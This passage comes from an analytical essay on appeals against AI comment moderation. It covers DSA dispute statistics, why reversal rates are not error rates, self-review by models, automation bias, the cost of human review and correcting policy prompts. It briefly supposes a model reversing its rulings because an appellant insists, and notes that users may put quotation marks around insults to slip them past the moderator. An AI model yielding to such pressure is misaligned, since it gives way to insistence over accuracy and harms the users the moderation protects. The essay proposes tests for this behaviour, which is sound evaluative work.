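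One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, publishes more detail. It is independent but began with a grant from the trust that runs the Meta-funded Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The table shows the cases in which its staff could see the disputed content.

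| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content, all rules | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Removed as harassment or bullying | 40 | 43% |
| Left content up, all rules | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Left up after a report of hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Left up after a report of harassment or bullying | 79 | 37% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

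Overall, the centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. But in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, or 72%, the platform did not supply the content and the user won by default. Counting those cases, platforms lost 88% of the time, a figure that reflects their cooperation more than their moderation. The same problem affects the headline figure in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), that more than three-quarters of decisions went against the platform.

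Defaults were most common for suspended accounts, where people have most at stake. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. Winning by default doesn't guarantee that users get their accounts back, and Appeals Centre Europe still lacks consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions. Those decisions took 65 days on average. YouTube maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments, which would exclude much of the political argument on its site.

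### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and those who know they broke a rule may not bother. The 30% and 59% figures therefore can't be read as error rates for all of the platforms' decisions.

Suppose an AI moderator removes 10,000 comments, 500 of them wrongly, so 5% of its removals are mistakes. One in ten of the authors it wronged appeals, which makes 50 justified appeals. Even if the reviewer never makes a mistake, the reversal rate depends on how many other people appeal:

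| Appeals from people who broke a rule | All appeals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95 (1% of 9,500) | 145 | 34% |
| 950 (10%) | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1,900 (20%) | 1,950 | 3% |

The moderator is equally accurate in every row. A forum could also lower its reversal rate by telling reviewers to refuse more appeals. It also can't test for political bias by comparing how often each side wins its appeals. If a party urges its supporters to contest every removal, their weaker appeals will lower that side's success rate, however fairly the moderator treats them.

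To estimate the error rate, the newspaper should have people check a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed. With a sample of 500 and a true error rate of 5%, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points. The newspaper also needs a sample of comments that stayed up, to estimate how many violations the moderator missed. Article 15 of the Act requires all but small companies to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, along with the number of complaints and reversals.

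### Can a model hear appeals against its own rulings?

A judge who heard appeals against their own decisions would fail Friendly's first requirement, an unbiased tribunal. A language model has no reputation to defend, but if it reviews its own decision using the same comment, thread and policy prompt, it will probably repeat any mistake it made the first time.

Of the 50 justified appeals in the example, an editor who catches 80% of errors would restore 40 comments. The original model would catch only 30% and restore 15. If the model reviews appeals first and the editor hears every one it refuses, together they would restore 43 (15, plus 80% of the remaining 35). That figure is slightly optimistic, because comments the model misjudges twice may be harder for the editor too. None of these arrangements helps the 450 people who were wronged and did not appeal.

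The 30% is an assumption. No published study appears to have measured how often a language model repeats its own moderation mistakes on appeal. But in Wang and Song's tests, models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes. A single model therefore probably repeats many of its own, and sending appeals to another company's model may help less than it seems.

A second look is more promising when it includes new information. If Ruth explains that she was quoting someone, a model that had missed the quotation would have a good reason to change its ruling. But an appeal comes from someone who wants a particular answer, and a model that adjusts its political answers to the person asking might also change a ruling just because the user insists. Nobody seems to have tested this on moderation appeals either.

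The newspaper could test it by taking removals that editors from both sides consider correct and writing several appeals against each. One might be polite, another furious, and a third repeat the same demand five times, but none would add information. A model that changes its rulings is responding to pressure. The newspaper should also submit matching appeals from supporters and opponents of the rent cap. It shouldn't judge the model only by how many wrongful removals it reverses, because a model that granted every appeal would restore all 50 of those comments along with every insult whose author appealed.

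One compromise is to let the model grant appeals but leave refusals to an editor. This saves the editor time, and no author loses an appeal on the model's decision alone. But the model's decision could still be final for Ben, who reported Ruth's insult and sees it reappear. Article 20 also makes no exception for automated decisions in the author's favour. If the newspaper adopts this compromise, an editor should regularly check a sample of the appeals the model grants, and Ben should be able to ask for a human review.

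### Reviewers who trust the computer

A human reviewer adds little if they just accept the model's ruling. If 50 of the appealed comments were wrongly removed, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would restore 40 of them. If that reviewer accepts the ruling without thinking half the time, they would restore only 20.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron described how hearing officers reviewing decisions by US government computer systems, on matters such as welfare benefits, tended to presume that the computer was right. This is an example of automation bias. Citron proposed warning officers about the bias and requiring them to explain how far they had relied on the computer's decision. The paper cites research in which people who had to give such an explanation showed less of the bias.

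This evidence predates language models, and a fluent explanation from a model might be even easier to accept than an unexplained decision. A newspaper can reduce the risk by hiding the model's ruling until the editor has written a provisional one. It can also add some deliberately wrong rulings to the queue and count how many the editor catches.

### Asking people to work for an appeal

An angry appeal takes seconds to send but much longer to investigate, and on Reddit volunteers do that work. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that asks banned people to do more of it. They had to answer questions about what they had done and whether they understood the community's rules before a moderator saw their appeal. Human moderators still made every decision.

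In a four-month experiment in a Reddit community with more than 29 million members, researchers split people who appealed into two groups at random. One group used AppealMod and the other used the usual process. About 70% of the AppealMod group gave up, including 91.3% of those whose first message was toxic. Yet moderators granted roughly the same number of appeals in both groups, which suggests that most people who gave up would have lost anyway.

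The equal totals could hide some unfairness. A few people with good cases may have given up because the questions were too much trouble, perhaps including some who were writing in a second language. Others may have won because the form helped them explain themselves. The experiment also concerned permanent bans, and people will put more effort into appealing one than into appealing a deleted comment. A chatbot can now complete such a form in seconds, so the questions may no longer discourage insincere appeals as well as they did.

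Ruth would only need to answer one question, whether the moderator misread her words, missed something in the thread or applied the wrong rule. The editor would then know where to look. A campaign suspended on the eve of a vote should be able to appeal directly to a person, without filling in a questionnaire.

### Appeals by the person who reported the comment

If the moderator leaves "Only an idiot could back this rent cap" untouched, Ruth has nothing to appeal, but Ben may feel that the newspaper has failed to protect him. Shim and Jhaver (2024) note in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* that people who report comments have few or no ways to appeal.

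In one study, 2,936 Americans were asked to report a post using one of 54 versions of a reporting form. People found the process more transparent when the form showed the community's guidelines, and felt more able to express their objections when it had a text box. In their suggestions, participants asked to hear the outcome, to know whether reviewers were politically neutral, and to be protected against people who use reports to silence others.

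Appeals against decisions to leave comments up can expose selective enforcement. If the moderator removes only one side's insults, that side's appeals will fail because each removal was correct. An editor will learn of the bias only if someone can also appeal the decisions to leave the other side's insults up.

The Digital Services Act gives people who submit a "notice" the same right to complain as authors, but Article 16 describes a notice as a report of content that someone considers illegal. Calling Ben an idiot is probably legal in most places, so his right to complain under the Act is less clear. In practice, Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes over content that breaks a platform's own rules. It decided in favour of these complaints more often than those from authors whose content had been removed. But more than 1,000 of the complaints it reviewed came from three organisations that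 campaign against hatred, which may have picked clear violations.

Letting both sides appeal creates new problems. If Ben's appeal succeeds, Ruth will lose a comment the newspaper had told her was acceptable, so she should have a chance to reply before the editor decides. Each of them should get one appeal, or the case could go back and forth indefinitely. Supporters of the rent cap might also organise hundreds of complaints about one comment. The editor should still review that comment only once, like any other. Under Article 23, platforms must warn people who frequently make clearly unfounded complaints and then stop processing their complaints for a time.

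### Is human review affordable?

York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that human moderators should decide appeals promptly and that people should be able to explain the context of what they wrote. This is one of eight recommendations they make for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They also want automated tools to assist rather than replace human moderators. They want companies to disclose their use of automation and to audit their systems and suppliers for bias, especially in languages with little training data. But they oppose laws that would force platforms to automate.

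In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that reviewing every contested decision by hand is neither practical nor desirable. YouTube alone removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. They think overworked reviewers would mostly approve the software's decisions, and they doubt that a quick review by a badly paid worker does much for anyone's dignity. They would prefer a smaller, better-trained team to study representative samples of decisions and improve the system. But they think anyone who would lose access to a platform entirely should generally be able to talk to a person.

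Griffin and Stallman believe that the Digital Services Act allows a platform to let a model reject complaints while staff study a sample, because the Act's preamble requires human review of complaint-handling systems and does not mention reviewing each complaint. Their reading is possible, but Article 20 requires staff to supervise the "decisions", which in context means the replies to individual complaints. A platform that rejected thousands of complaints this way would be taking a legal risk.

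The cost also depends on which decisions people review. YouTube's figure of a billion comments counts removals, not appeals. Across the EU, users contested 165 million decisions in two years. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take 5.5 million hours, or about 1,600 full-time staff working 1,700 hours a year for those two years. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,100 staff. Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators worldwide when Griffin and Stallman wrote, so the largest companies could probably afford a brief human review of every appeal. Careful review would require many more staff, and the number of appeals would probably grow if more of them succeeded.

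A newspaper should have a person decide every appeal, because the workload is manageable. Even 1,000 appeals at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, spread over the time it takes to remove 10,000 comments. A very large platform would do better to guarantee careful human review for suspensions and election cases, and to let models sort the remaining appeals for a faster human decision. Griffin and Stallman's samples would still be necessary, because even perfect review of appeals would miss the mistakes that nobody contested.

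### Correcting the rule for everyone

An appeal can also help people who never appealed. Suppose 200 of the 500 wrongful removals happened because the model removes comments that quote an insult in order to object to it, as Ben's did when he repeated Ruth's "idiot". About 20 of the 200 would be among the 50 justified appeals, enough for an editor to notice the pattern. The newspaper could then add an example to the policy prompt and run the model again on all 10,000 removed comments. If the rerun found 150 of the 200, it would find almost four times as many wrongful removals as the editor did by hearing individual appeals.

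Citron argues that the usual way of applying the *Mathews* factors misses this benefit. Finding a flaw in a computer system is expensive but has to be paid for only once, while the benefit grows with every later case. For example, a programming error in Colorado's benefits system imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients. An expert investigation might look too expensive for one patient's hearing, but not if it protected thousands. In the newspaper's case, spending $3,000 to restore one comment would be ridiculous, but spread over 150 comments it comes to $20 each, and the investigation should also prevent future mistakes.

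After correcting the policy prompt, the newspaper should restore the affected comments and tell everyone who wrote one, even those who had not complained. It should also keep the cases as tests. Citron recommended that agencies test their systems on invented cases with known answers before launch, during use and whenever the policy changes. A forum should also run its tests again whenever its supplier updates the model, since an update could bring back an old mistake.

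A correction can create new errors. Once people learn that the moderator allows quoted insults, some will put quotation marks around words like "idiot" to get their own insults through. The newspaper should therefore test the new wording on real insults as well as on the comments it wants to restore.

Appeals can also skew the rules in favour of whoever appeals most. If opponents of the rent cap contest every removal and supporters rarely do, editors will find more of the mistakes that hurt opponents and fix those first. Checking random samples of decisions from both sides would reveal some of the mistakes that supporters never contested. Before adopting any correction, the newspaper should test it on side-swapped pairs to check that a quoted insult gets the same ruling whether the person quoting it supports or opposes the cap.
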